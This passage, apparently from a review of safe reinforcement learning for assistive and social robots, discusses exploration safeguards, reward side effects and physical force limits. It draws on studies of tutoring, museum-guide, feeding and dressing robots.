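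The filter is outside the learned policy, so learning can't weaken it and engineers can test it separately. They also have to decide what the robot does when the filter blocks an action, since silence does not help a child who is stuck.

A robot with a *cautious starting policy* begins with behaviour that already works fairly well and departs from it only slightly. If it starts from the therapist's usual prompts, it might need to explore only 5% of the time. In a session of 40 prompts, that means two random prompts and about 0.3 upsets. The other 38 prompts are also much better than random ones.

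*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) describes a way to limit exploration in tasks such as hovering a helicopter, where random actions cause crashes. The program first copies a safe but imperfect controller and stores the situations it encounters. It then makes small random changes to the controller's actions. If the current situation is further than a set distance from every stored one, the program treats it as risky and returns to the original behaviour.

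The method was tested on control and business tasks, and it fits people less well. A robot can slightly change its volume or the delay before a hint, but it can't move from praise to a joke in small steps. With people, a situation's similarity to familiar ones is also a poor guide to its danger. A child who is quiet because she is concentrating and one who is quiet because she is frightened may produce almost identical sensor readings, so the robot would treat the frightened child as a familiar case.

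The robot can also learn its starting policy by practising on simulated users, as Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2022) suggest for autism therapy in *Personalized Behaviour Models*. But they note that the two projects they cite for this idea did not test it with real users, and that the simulated users did not behave like autistic people.

A robot can also ask for help only in unfamiliar surroundings. In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the program pauses for approval with probability pᶠ, where f is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings. The chance of asking falls to about 13% after three questions if p is 0.5, but is still 90% after ten if p is 0.99. The tests used a simple grid world with a programmed "parent", whereas a robot at home would need an adult available to answer.

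The fifth safeguard, *constrained reinforcement learning*, sets a limit on expected harm. The table includes it for comparison.

| Safeguard | Assumption in the invented example | Upsets a session from exploration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 random prompts, 2 of 12 bad | 1.3 |
| Action list | Reviewers remove one bad prompt | 0.7, probably milder |
| Permitted set | No bad prompts after mistakes, which are half of all moments | 0.7 |
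| Filter that caps exploration | Two random prompts a session | 0.3 |
| Filter that retires bad prompts | The robot notices every upset | 1.0 at first, at most 2 in the whole course |
| Cautious starting policy | 5% random instead of 20% | 0.3 |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Limit set at 0.5 | Up to 0.5 on average, if the robot estimates harm correctly |

The safeguards work better together. With the shorter action list, the permitted set and the cap of two random prompts a session, the figure is about 0.09 upsets per session, or one in eleven sessions. The cap also slows learning, because the robot needs at least six sessions to try all 11 prompts once.

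### Why a limit on average harm can fail one person

Constrained reinforcement learning gives each action two scores, a reward r and a harm c. In the reading example, c could be 1 when a prompt upsets the child and 0 otherwise. The robot looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward among those whose expected total harm, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …, is at most a limit d.

A separate limit on harm is better than subtracting a penalty from the reward. If a minute of attention earns 1 point and upsetting the child loses 5, a robot that upsets the child once to gain ten minutes of attention nets 5 points. With a limit, extra attention cannot offset harm beyond d.

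But "expected" means an average. Suppose one policy serves 20 children and the limit is 0.5 upsets a session. If 19 children are never upset and the twentieth is upset ten times every session, the average is 0.5 and the policy is within the limit. A separate policy for each child avoids that problem, but a child who has nine calm sessions and one with five upsets still averages 0.5. García and Fernández similarly note that maximising expected total reward does not prevent rare large losses. A project should therefore set the limit for each person and each session, and use a filter to end exploration when the session reaches it.

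The limit may also fail while the robot is learning, because the robot has to estimate harm from experience, and its estimate can be wrong after only a few trials. If a prompt upsets a child one time in three, the chance that it upsets no one in three tries is (2/3)³, or about 30%. In that case, the robot would estimate the prompt's harm as zero and might use it freely.

Designers can have the robot treat every untried prompt as harmful until an adult approves it or there is enough evidence that it's safe, but the robot then learns more slowly. Constrained learning is a reasonable extra protection against frustration or boredom, but it's unsuitable for preventing falls, because the robot would have to cause some falls to learn how likely they are.

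### A month at home with a maths robot

*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning robot placed in the homes of 17 autistic children aged 3 to 7 for an average of 41 days. Nobody operated it or approved its actions, and families switched it on when they liked. The robot, Kiwi, sat on a child-sized table with a touchscreen and played a space explorer whom the child helped to get home by playing maths games, such as counting moon rocks into a box.

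Kiwi could vary only the difficulty of a game (five levels) and the amount of help in a hint (four levels). If a child had put too few crystals in a box, the hints ranged from repeating the goal to saying exactly how many more to add. The software presented the games in random order, and a fixed rule moved the child on after more than five mistakes. At worst, Kiwi could set a game that was much too hard or give a useless hint.

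Kiwi learned by *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of scores for each action in each state. Kiwi's table had 50 scores for difficulty (ten games at five levels) and 40 for hints. After each game, the software moved the score for the difficulty level used toward the reward received, and it increasingly chose levels with high scores. The team gave Kiwi a starting point using a model of children's performance from an earlier study of 31 typically developing preschoolers.

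The reward for difficulty was the level number if the child made five mistakes or fewer, and minus the level number otherwise, so a level 4 game earned +4 or −4. The reward for hints was higher when the robot gave less help, but the penalty for strong help was smaller when the child had made mistakes or asked for help.

The difficulty reward can favor levels at which a child fails more often. If a child succeeds at level c with probability p, the average reward is c(2p − 1). For a child who succeeds 70% of the time at level 5 and 95% of the time at level 2, the robot averages 2.0 points a game at level 5 and 1.8 at level 2. It would therefore choose level 5, where the child fails three games in ten. That may suit a child who enjoys a challenge, but not one who cries after failing.

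Kiwi needed more than 100 games before its choice of difficulty began to settle. The children played about 13 games a session, so this took about ten of the average child's 14 sessions. Kiwi's choice of hints settled faster, after 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help.

The slow start may have mainly affected the children who found maths hardest. The team could measure engagement for only seven children, who were engaged 65% of the time on average, with no decline over the month. Those who ended up with easier games were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children had to play many games that were too hard before Kiwi found the right level. But seven children is a very small sample, and children who struggle with maths may lose interest anyway.

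All 16 children who took both maths tests improved, by an average of about 7 points on each of two subtests. The study had no comparison group, and every child was also receiving full-time education and therapy. The children improved whether or not Kiwi had settled on a level for them, so its learning may have contributed little. The paper reports no measure of distress, so it is unclear how often children became upset because a game was too hard.

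Adjusting difficulty may not require exploration. Clabaugh and colleagues describe an earlier month-long study by Scassellati and others, in which a robot working with autistic children changed the difficulty when their past performance crossed fixed thresholds. A rule such as "go down a level after two failures" adjusts the difficulty within one session and needs no random trials. Kiwi's designers did not compare it with such a rule, and anyone proposing that a robot learn to set difficulty during live use should make that comparison first.

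### Random stories and random moods

The two projects with the highest exploration rates used a small furry robot called Tega in schools near Boston. In Park, Grover and colleagues' *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, the rate started at 70% and fell to 20% by the fifth session. Tega initially explored far more often than the invented reading robot, which did so 20% of the time, but the risk was limited because Tega chose only one or two stories a session, from 81 picture books that literacy experts had selected for the age group. A bad choice meant a dull or difficult story. To judge risk, a planner therefore needs to know how many choices the robot makes and how bad the worst one is, as well as the exploration rate.

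The 67 children, aged 4 to 6, were bilingual or learning English. In two of the three groups, Tega told each child a story once a week for six to eight weeks and asked questions about it, and the child then retold it. One of these groups heard stories chosen by a policy that learned from each child, and the other heard a fixed sequence. The third group had no robot. Before the study, all three groups got about three-quarters of the target words wrong. Afterwards, the group with the learning policy got 51% wrong, the fixed-sequence group 61% and the group with no robot 75%.

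This is better evidence for live learning than the Kiwi study, because the comparison group had the same robot. It does not show that exploration was necessary, since no group had a robot that matched stories to the child's level by a simple rule. The policies were also still changing when the study ended. On average, each of the 120 combinations of situation and action had come up fewer than four times.

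Park and colleagues also found higher skin conductance in children who interacted with the learning robot, and took this as a sign of attention and engagement. But skin conductance also rises with stress, so a project with anxious children should not use it as a measure of enjoyment.

*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, by Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, describes a robot called Tega that played a Spanish word game with preschoolers aged 3 to 5. Tega chose its own emotional reaction to each step from seven options, including doing nothing. Its exploration rate, the share of reactions it picked at random, was 75% in the first session, 50% in the second and 25% after that. At 75%, each reaction comes up at least one time in ten, whatever the child's mood.

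Tega's reactions included acting frustrated, or yawning and saying it was tired. According to software that estimates mood from the face, children's mood dropped sharply in the ten seconds after the robot acted sad. Reviewers could have removed sad behaviour from the list before any child met the robot.

Over the study, children's measured mood rose by 7 points on a scale from −100 to 100 in the group with the learning robot and fell by 18 points in the group with a robot that did not learn. The result is encouraging but tentative, because the analysis included only 18 of the 34 children, nine in each group.

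The robot also failed to learn what to do when a child was unhappy. It started with a rule to mirror the child's mood, and this part of the policy hardly changed because the software never detected a child in a sustained bad mood. The robot would therefore probably have acted unhappy around an unhappy child. Any robot that learns from ordinary sessions will have this problem, although Gordon and colleagues described the lack of change as surprising. Such a robot gets the least practice in the rare situations where a good response matters most, so people should write those responses in advance.

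It is particularly doubtful that a robot should learn emotional reactions while working with autistic children. Stolarz and colleagues found no demonstrated benefit from a robot that displays its own emotions in autism therapy, and cite a concern that such displays could overwhelm the children. Many autistic children also express emotion in ways that software may misread, which would give the robot the wrong rewards.

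### A museum guide that could not skip steps

In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022) used permitted sets on Lindsey, a robot tour guide in a museum in Lincoln, England. Lindsey had 11 actions and a list of what could follow each one. For example, after leading visitors to an exhibit, it had to describe that exhibit. It could then give more detail, go to an exhibit it had not yet visited, or end the tour. The lists ruled out nonsensical sequences, such as describing an exhibit before reaching it, but did nothing to keep visitors from getting bored.

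Lindsey had already given thousands of tours in a fixed order, and the team used those records as the robot's starting knowledge. Lindsey then chose the order itself for eight weeks and learned from how engaged visitors appeared on its camera. To encourage it to try less familiar actions, the learning method gave each action a bonus that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times Lindsey had tried that action in that situation.

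The bonus makes the robot treat a rarely tried action as if it might be excellent. That is acceptable with museum visitors, who can walk away. With people who have dementia, a robot should instead assume that a rarely tried action might upset them.

Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits than on the fixed tours, and tours reached the end about 30% more often. The team then brought back the fixed tour for two weeks, and both figures returned to about their earlier level. This check, which few projects run, makes the improvement much more convincing. Even in a busy museum, the robot had tried only about 13% of the possible combinations of situation and action by the start of 2022.

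### What the reward encourages

The tours got longer, but the robot stopped asking visitors whether they wanted more detail and decided for them. Visitors also looked less engaged during the learning weeks than before or after, although Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have confused the engagement detector.

Lindsey's reward was positive at every step, even when engagement was low, and Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that this favours longer tours. A step earned about 0.17 on average with low engagement and 0.83 with high engagement, so twelve steps with a bored visitor earned more (about 2.0) than two steps with a fascinated one (about 1.7). This does little harm in a museum, but a care-home resident who is too polite or confused to leave could spend an hour with a robot that is rewarded for every minute.

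In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella and colleagues argue that a measure such as engagement can itself cause harm. A robot rewarded for engagement or acceptance is rewarded for the same outcomes that could let it manipulate someone. For example, a therapy robot might stick to exercises that a patient finds comfortable and avoid harder ones that the patient needs. Andriella and colleagues recommend measuring *productive* engagement, the kind that leads to learning or recovery, but it is still an open question how a robot could measure this reliably.

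Other rewards have their own side effects:

| Reward | What the robot may learn to do | A limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use | Delay the goodbye or start another round | A fixed session length |
| Smiles or attention on camera | Joke, perform and avoid hard tasks | No reward for facial expression |
| Correct answers | Give the answer away | Less reward when the robot gave more help |
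| Difficulty reached | Accept frequent failure | An automatic step down after two failures |
| Following the robot's suggestions | Keep pushing a reluctant person | One clear refusal ends the activity |

Park and colleagues weighted engagement and learning equally so that the robot would not always choose the hardest story. This is more sensible than using engagement alone, but the engagement half can still lead the robot to favor whatever is entertaining.

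The best measure of success is often too slow to use as a reward. A memory test every two weeks might show whether the exercises help, but not which of several hundred hints made the difference. The robot needs a quick substitute, such as whether the person's next move was correct. The team should compare that substitute with the memory test and stop the learning if the reward rises while the test scores do not.

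### How personalisation itself can do harm

A robot can also harm someone by learning their habits well. Andriella and colleagues warn that a robot that anticipates every need may leave a person passive, less confident and eventually less able. The robot would still score well on its own measures, because tasks get done quickly and the person rarely objects. Andriella and colleagues also mention a care home resident who refused to sleep without a robotic seal. Someone who depends on a robot may also lose confidence or ability when the project ends and the robot leaves.

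A robot's model of a person can also become wrong and stay wrong. Suppose the memory coach first meets a woman on a bad day and estimates that she needs easy exercises. She completes the easy exercises it gives her, which makes the robot more certain of its estimate, and it never offers the harder exercise that would show the estimate was wrong.

Occasional exploration is the natural remedy, so designers should not reduce it to zero once the robot seems to have settled. Andriella and colleagues recommend some exploration throughout a robot's use, but note that unpredictability can be especially stressful for autistic children. For these children, they suggest *bounded* exploration, in which the robot introduces new things gradually and openly, with a carer or clinician involved where appropriate. A therapist might say, "Today the robot is going to try a new kind of hint", and then let the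 child choose when it does so.

Privacy is at risk too, because the robot can infer things the person never told it. A person may agree to let the coach record moves and response times without realising that slower responses could reveal a worsening illness. If the learned model were reused with somebody else, the robot would also apply assumptions that fitted only the first person. Andriella and colleagues also worry that a robot may treat people as profiles to optimise, but concede there is little direct evidence of this so far.

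Their first recommendation is to ask whether personalisation is necessary. Their example is an imagined robot, much like the memory coach, that gives older adults cognitive training. It adapts only the difficulty of exercises, the frequency of reminders and the style of encouragement. Users can choose a different exercise or temporarily switch the adaptation off, and therapists regularly check what the robot has concluded about each user. These limits are sensible, but they come from expert workshops and earlier research, not from a trial.

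### Setting limits for the memory coach

The day centre has already decided that its coach may learn only which hint to give first and how long to wait. For difficulty, it can use a fixed rule. It could let the coach explore when the therapist is no longer approving each hint, on these terms:

- No exploration in a person's first session, in the first five minutes of any session, or after two mistakes in a row.
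- At most two exploratory hints a session, each one step more or less helpful than the therapist's usual choice.
- A filter that retires any hint that upsets the person until the therapist reinstates it.
- A reward for a correct next move, reduced when the hint gave more help, with nothing for smiles or time spent.
- A written response for a person who is distressed, which learning can't change.

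These limits also restrict what the coach can learn. At two exploratory hints per session, it can try at most 40 over 20 sessions. If it had six kinds of hint and three situations to learn about, it could try each combination only about twice, which is too few to tell a good hint from a lucky one. With two kinds of hint, it could try each combination six or seven times. The centre should therefore have the therapist choose the two most promising hints for each person and let the coach learn only which of them works better.

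## Letting children act as the robot's teacher

The safeguards described so far try to prevent early errors or keep them mild. Another approach makes the errors part of the activity. If an adult introduces the robot as a beginner and the child as its teacher, the child expects wrong answers and can correct them.

In the late 1960s, before teachable robots existed, researchers discovered that children who tutored other children made more progress than the children they tutored, as *Social/dialogical roles of social robots in supporting children's learning of language* recounts. Explaining helps tutors notice and fix gaps in their own knowledge. Children may also work harder for a pupil than for themselves, which psychologists call the *protégé effect*.

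In SPARC, an adult can cancel an action before the robot carries it out. Here the robot acts first and the child judges the result, so every error reaches the child. The method's safety therefore depends on how much harm the robot's worst possible answer could do.

### A French quiz with several robots in one classroom

*Robots and Children that Learn Together* describes a test of this idea in a UK primary school, using a robot that learned live. The researchers recruited 58 children aged 8 to 9 and analysed data from 53. Each child taught the robot, a small humanoid called JD, in one French game and practised another game alone on a tablet. In the vocabulary game, the robot had to pick the French for head, hand, foot, belly or eye from three options. In the grammar game, it had to decide whether a phrase such as "une table" was feminine, masculine or plural.

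A week before the session, the children met the robot as a group and practised with the feedback buttons. Two days before it, their teachers taught them the French. During the session, the robot answered 15 questions, and the child tapped "right" or "wrong" after each answer. Several children did this at the same time in one classroom, whereas SPARC would have required a separate adult for each robot.

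The robot started every session with no French vocabulary, so its first answers were guesses. If each word comes up three times and the child marks every answer accurately, the robot should be right a third of the time on the first try, two-thirds on the second and always on the third, so the child can see it improve within one session.

The children's marks were right 89% of the time for vocabulary and 74% for grammar. Over 15 questions, that is about two wrong marks in the vocabulary game and four in the grammar game.

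### What a wrong mark does

Like Kiwi, the maths robot, JD learns from a table of scores and picks the answer with the highest one. Every score, Q, starts at 0, and each mark changes the score of the answer JD gave:

Q′ = Q + α(h − Q)

Here h is +1 if the child tapped "right" and −1 if the child tapped "wrong". The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single mark moves the score.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot translates "head" as *pied*, which means foot. The child marks this wrong, and the score for *pied* falls from 0 to −0.5. Later the robot tries *pied* again and the child taps "right" by mistake. The score rises to −0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5), or 0.25. Unless another answer has a higher score, the robot now favours *pied*. The mistaken tap outweighs the earlier correct one because the rule gives the latest mark the most weight.

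A robot that always picks the highest score would return to *pied* only if the child had also marked down the other two answers, including the correct one. The robot is more likely to repeat *pied* because the child marked it wrongly on the first showing, which raises its score from 0 to 0.5. The robot then gives the same wrong answer next time, but this lets the child correct the mistake, which lowers the score to −0.25.

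A child who teaches the robot a mistake does not have to learn it too, because the tablet has an answer key that the child's marks cannot change. In *Gender Differences in Learning-by-Teaching a Social Robot* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo, 2025), the tablet showed the correct answer after every mark, and a help button showed it at any time. *Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025), a doctoral thesis that analyses the same study, reports that the robot's scores were reset to zero before each new child, so no mistakes carried over from one child to the next.

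These are good protections, although the published results do not show whether any child learned a particular error from the robot. A simple improvement would be to let children change their mark after seeing the correct answer, so that the child is still the teacher but the robot learns from the corrected mark.

The answer key also means the robot never needed the child's help. The designers could have loaded the right answers from the start, but they left them out so that the child would have something to teach.

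### Did the children learn more?

Two weeks later, the children who had taught the robot vocabulary scored an average of 0.90 points higher than before the session, while those who had practised on the tablet scored 1.70 points lower. This was the only significant difference in learning between the two methods. The paper's abstract reports higher retention "especially on the grammar task", but its results section shows no significant difference for grammar. The thesis reports a retention benefit only for vocabulary.

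The vocabulary result is also weaker than it looks, because the robot group started with lower scores. The thesis gives average starting scores of 54% for the robot group and 64% for the tablet group. The test seems to have had 15 questions (five words in three rounds), which would put the robot group about 1.5 points behind at the start. It gained 2.6 points more than the tablet group, so it would have finished only about one point ahead.

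Tarakli also concludes that teaching the robot helped children with less prior knowledge the most. That conclusion rests on comparing weaker pupils with stronger ones, who had less room to improve. Tarakli and Di Nuovo (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Learning-by-Teaching a Social Robot on Students*, make a fairer comparison between weaker pupils who taught the robot and weaker pupils who used the tablet. Those who taught the robot gained 4.63 points immediately afterwards, and those who used the tablet gained 0.92. After two weeks, the gains were 2.38 and −0.08. The groups had only 16 and 13 children, and neither difference was statistically significant.

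The researchers left out one child who had scored zero on the first test, because they had designed the activity to consolidate knowledge rather than introduce it. That makes sense in an experiment, but ordinary classes include such children, who are the least able to notice when the robot is wrong.

The study also does not show whether the robot's live learning mattered. As Tarakli acknowledges, no group taught a robot that followed a script, so the children might have learned just as much from a robot that only appeared to learn.

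### Which mistakes help

In *Teaching social robots* (Bowman-Smith, Aitken and colleagues, 2025), 114 children aged 8 to 11 in Canada taught a NAO robot named Beta which planet, country, province and city imaginary aliens came from. The children had a map with the answers, and a hidden researcher triggered Beta's scripted replies. Each child taught one of three versions of Beta and then took a test without the map.

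| Beta's answers | Teaching actions per opportunity | Child's test score (out of 8) | Child's rating of how much Beta learned (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.31 | 4.43 | 3.80 |
| Wrong on new material, then right | 1.78 | 4.69 | 3.92 |
| Right on new material, then wrong | 1.72 | 5.87 | 3.43 |

Children taught Beta more when it made mistakes of either kind. They checked the map, told Beta whether it was right, and sometimes gave the answer or explained the rule. But they scored better on the test only when Beta made the strange kind of mistake, getting something right and then seeming to forget it. The amount of teaching did not explain the higher scores. Bowman-Smith and colleagues suspect that surprise made the children pay closer attention. The late mistakes may also have led them to reconsider a rule they thought they had finished with.

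A robot that really learns from a child tends to make mistakes at first and then get things right. In this experiment, children who taught a robot that behaved this way did not score measurably better than children whose robot made no mistakes. This is evidence against the idea that a child benefits simply from watching the robot learn.

However, *Comparing a Robot Tutee to a Human Tutee in a Learning-By-Teaching Scenario* (Serholt, Ekström and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which children's handwriting improved significantly only when their robot pupil improved between sessions. The robot's progress may matter more over several sessions than within one hour. A scripted robot can also show progress, and a child's wrong marks cannot spoil it, but the script misleads children about whether their teaching had any effect. Anyone proposing live learning for this purpose should first compare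 it with a scripted beginner.

The experiment also gives a reason to test the children instead of asking them how much they learned. Their ratings of their own learning matched their test scores only when Beta made no mistakes.

### Responsibility for the robot's progress

A child who teaches a robot may feel responsible for how well it does. This can motivate the child, but if the child marks badly, the robot stays bad at the task and classmates may notice. In the grammar game, marking accuracy varied so much (a standard deviation of 29 percentage points) that at least one child must have marked fewer than half of the answers correctly. That child's robot probably learned much wrong grammar. The child might conclude that they are a poor teacher, or get fed up, as children did when a robot failed repeatedly in the experiment by Parreira and colleagues.

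Tarakli and colleagues found a possible sign of this pressure. Among the girls who taught the robot, those who learned more tended to feel less competent (a correlation of −0.7). The researchers suggest that the role may have been a burden for them. The pattern did not appear among boys or among girls using the tablet. With only 16 girls and an exploratory analysis, it could easily be due to chance. A later project could check for it with a few questions after the session.

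Children can form especially strong bonds with a robot they teach, as Tarakli warns, so a reset could upset a child who has taught the same robot for weeks. Before the first lesson, staff should decide what will happen to the robot's memory and tell the children. They should also explain that if the robot doesn't improve, that is the designers' problem and not the child's fault.

An adult still needs to be nearby. Tarakli points out that obvious supervision could make children feel watched and less in charge of the lesson, and suggests that teachers monitor discreetly. Discreet monitoring is reasonable for a vocabulary quiz, where the adult is watching for signs that a child is bored or unhappy and does not have to stop a dangerous action.

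### Where the method stops being useful

The method suits quiz-like tasks with a few possible answers, a known right one, and no harm if the robot gets it wrong. Tarakli suggests using the same format for mathematics, history or science. The child must also know enough to judge the answers, so the ordinary lesson has to come first.

Letting children act as the teacher is much less useful when the robot has to learn how to treat them. JD learned French, but its designers had programmed its gestures and the prompts it gave when a child hesitated. A project could ask children to mark each of the robot's hints as helpful or unhelpful, but it would have no answer key for checking their marks, and a child might well prefer a hint that gives the answer away.

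In therapy, this method can work only if patients can practise the skill they need by teaching it to the robot. Handwriting is one such skill. *It Is Not the Robot Who Learns, It Is Me* (Gargot, Asselborn and colleagues, 2021) describes a 10-year-old boy with severely impaired writing who had been refusing to write. Over 20 weekly sessions with an occupational therapist, he corrected a robot's bad handwriting and played games that trained his pen control. He stopped avoiding writing, and his handwriting and posture improved. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one boy, and the games may have helped as much as the teaching.

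Del Lucchese, Di Lieto and colleagues (2026), in *A story for Pepper and Nao*, say that evidence in rehabilitation is scarce and mostly limited to single cases. They plan a trial with 80 children aged 7 to 16 who have conditions affecting movement, such as cerebral palsy. The children will help a robot put picture stories in order over 20 to 25 sessions, with a clinician present. Each child will first try the task in a practice session, which is a sensible way to find out whether teaching suits them.

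The day centre should not use this approach for its memory coach. A person with mild dementia may not remember the right answer and may take the robot's mistake for their own. Being asked to correct the robot could also feel like another memory test.

The method is unsafe for physical care because a robot learning to feed people this way would have to hit their teeth with the spoon before they could mark the attempt as wrong.

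## Protecting people from physical harm by a robot that learns

A robot that feeds, dresses or lifts people has to touch them, so one wrong action can hurt someone before anyone can stop it. Engineers usually split the robot's control into two parts to deal with this. A learned policy proposes each movement, such as bringing the spoon 3 cm closer to the mouth. A separate safety system, which learning cannot change, limits the arm's speed, force and range of movement, and stops the arm when it reaches a limit. This system does the same job as the action filter for a talking robot, but checks physical quantities.

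*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes one such system. The arm moves at full speed while it cannot reach the person. When contact becomes possible, the system slows the arm until its energy is too low to cause pain or injury. Other systems act after contact. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports tests of two responses to a collision, stopping and moving away, on a robot covered with touch-sensitive pads.

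### How a pain limit becomes a speed limit

The calculation starts from the largest force that a part of the body can take without pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how engineers convert that force into a maximum speed. They treat a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the part of the robot's mass that acts at the point of contact (m_R) and the mass of the body part it hits (m_H). The spring is the flesh, with stiffness k. If the robot arrives at speed v, the flesh absorbs this much energy by the time it is most compressed:

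½ × μ × v², where μ = (m_R × m_H) ÷ (m_R + m_H)

A spring under force F stores F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = F_max ÷ √(μk)

Suppose the robot and a man's arm each count as 4 kg, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre and the force limit is 100 newtons (all invented figures). Then μ is 2 kg and the robot may move at about 0.32 metres per second. If his arm is trapped against a table, it cannot move away and behaves like a very large mass, so the safe speed falls to about 0.22 metres per second.

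If the child's arm counts as 1 kg and nothing else changes, the formula oddly raises the permitted speed to 0.5 metres per second, because the robot pushes a light arm aside more easily. So a designer can't make a robot safe for children just by entering a child's weight. The designer also needs a force limit based on children, which nobody seems to have.

The robot's posture also affects the force of a collision, because it changes how much of the robot's mass acts at the point of contact. Researchers testing the touch-sensitive pads ran their robot at 0.5 metres per second because a collision at that speed exceeds a 280-newton limit in some arm positions.

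### What a gentle robot can still do wrong

Limits on speed and force protect people from hard blows and crushing, even when the robot has learned a badly wrong policy. They protect much less against a slow, light movement at the wrong moment.

| Event | Why the limits may not prevent it | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The spoon arrives while the person is coughing | The spoon moves slowly and barely touches | The person signals for each bite |
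| The person chokes | The food does the harm | Suitable food, and a carer trained to respond |
| A sleeve pulls a stiff shoulder the wrong way | A small force can hurt a damaged joint | A therapist sets the permitted arm positions |
| The robot spills hot tea | The robot never touches the person | No hot liquids |
| A lifting robot stops halfway | Stopping leaves the person in the air | A slow automatic descent, and a carer at the bedside |
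| A two-legged robot falls on someone | Its weight does the harm | A stable base, or distance |

The last two rows show that stopping is not always the safe choice. A table-mounted arm can usually be designed to hold still when it loses power, but a humanoid that loses power mid-step may collapse. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods for coping with falls and broken hardware among current research topics. For now, a planner should treat the area within falling distance of a humanoid as dangerous even when the robot is standing still.

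When a robot feeds someone, timing is a separate research problem. *WAFFLE* (2025), for example, describes a wearable system that estimates when an eater is ready for the next bite. A force limit could not provide that information, because the same light touch of a spoon on the lips may be welcome at one moment and make someone gag a few seconds later.

### A feeding robot that learned at the plate

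*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a feeding robot that learns how to pick up unfamiliar food and when to ask the person eating for help. It uses a *contextual bandit*, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the robot observes a situation, chooses one action and gets immediate feedback on the result. Trying out actions is fairly harmless here, because a failed attempt leaves the food on the plate.

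A robot that asks the eater for help is more likely to succeed but gives the eater more work. The researchers therefore modeled how tiring the questions are, using an online study of 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without any. A robot using this model balanced success against the eater's workload better than one that never asked and one that always asked. It also adjusted its questions for people with mobility limitations, whose workload was higher. The researchers then ran a user study with 19 people, one of whom had severe mobility limitations.

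This is a sensible choice of what to learn, but the studies provide limited evidence about people who need feeding. They made up 14 of the 106 people whose data was used for the workload model and one of the 19 in the user study. The results also cover only getting food onto the fork, the safer part of feeding, so they don't show whether a robot could safely learn how to approach a mouth.

Newer feeding projects tend to ask people what they want rather than learn it by trial and error. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) summarises one such project, FEAST. Its developers consulted 21 people with disabilities, then ran the robot in a home for five days with two community researchers. Users typed or spoke their preferences, and a language model used these to change the robot's *behaviour tree*, a structured plan of the steps it may take.

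Designers can also reduce the danger at the mouth without any learning. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) fitted a new utensil to Obi, a commercial feeding robot, and four care-home residents with mobility limitations compared it with the robot's ordinary spoon. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) tested a robot on nine able-bodied people, with 60 feeds each, and in the home of a man with severe motor impairments. The able-bodied volunteers could turn their heads away from a spoon that arrived too fast, which some people who need feeding cannot do.

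### A dressing robot trained in simulation

*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pulls a long sleeve onto a person's arm while the arm moves. The robot first trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with many body sizes, arm positions and garments. The simulated arms stayed still because the simulator could not reliably handle cloth on a moving arm. It also could not model forces realistically.

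The team next tested the policy in a second simulator where the arms did move. The sleeve covered only 36% of the upper arm on average. Testing in simulation revealed this weakness without catching a sleeve on a real person's elbow.

They then ran the imperfect policy on eight adults aged 21 to 29, for 24 trials each. The robot did not learn during these 192 trials. Afterwards, the team used the recordings to retrain the policy with both camera images and force readings, rewarding progress up the arm and penalising excessive force. The early errors therefore affected young adult volunteers who could ask the robot to stop, and the robot never tried actions at random.

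The final test had 12 adults aged 21 to 39 and 264 trials, 168 of them with the new policy. The participants copied or improvised large arm movements meant to represent tremors, spasms and changes of posture. On average, the robot covered 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. In the 48 trials that allowed a fair comparison, the new policy did better than two earlier methods. Participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable.

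Several things were fixed before the robot touched anyone:

- The robot already held the garment, and the person's arm started within its reach.
- The arm yielded when pushed, a technique known as *impedance control*.
- A trial ended if the force passed 18 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.8 kg.
- A trial also ended if the person asked, if the robot made no progress for more than 10 steps, or after 80 steps.

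The 18-newton limit is far stricter than the 280-newton limit in the electronic-skin experiment, which applies to a brief knock. The stricter limit seems right for dressing, where a snagged sleeve can keep pulling for many seconds. However, the force readings were noisy because the robot estimated them from its joints, and each step took about a second. A sleeve can tighten a good deal in that time, so anyone reviewing a similar project should ask how often the safety system checks the force.

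The study also tested a version of the usual division, an earlier method that uses a model to predict the force of each proposed movement and blocks any that would exceed a threshold. In the simulation with moving arms, this method covered 37% of the upper arm, compared with 36% with no filter and 64% for the new policy. Hao and colleagues explain that prediction works less well when the arm's next movement is unknown.

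The percentages measure how much of the sleeve went on, not how often someone got hurt, so they don't justify dropping the separate limits and relying on the policy to learn to be gentle. Hao and colleagues also kept the 18-newton stop, which acts on measured force rather than a prediction. A learned policy that responds to force can make dressing smoother, but the reward for faster progress can still outweigh its penalty for force. The fixed stop halts the robot at 18 newtons regardless of that trade-off.

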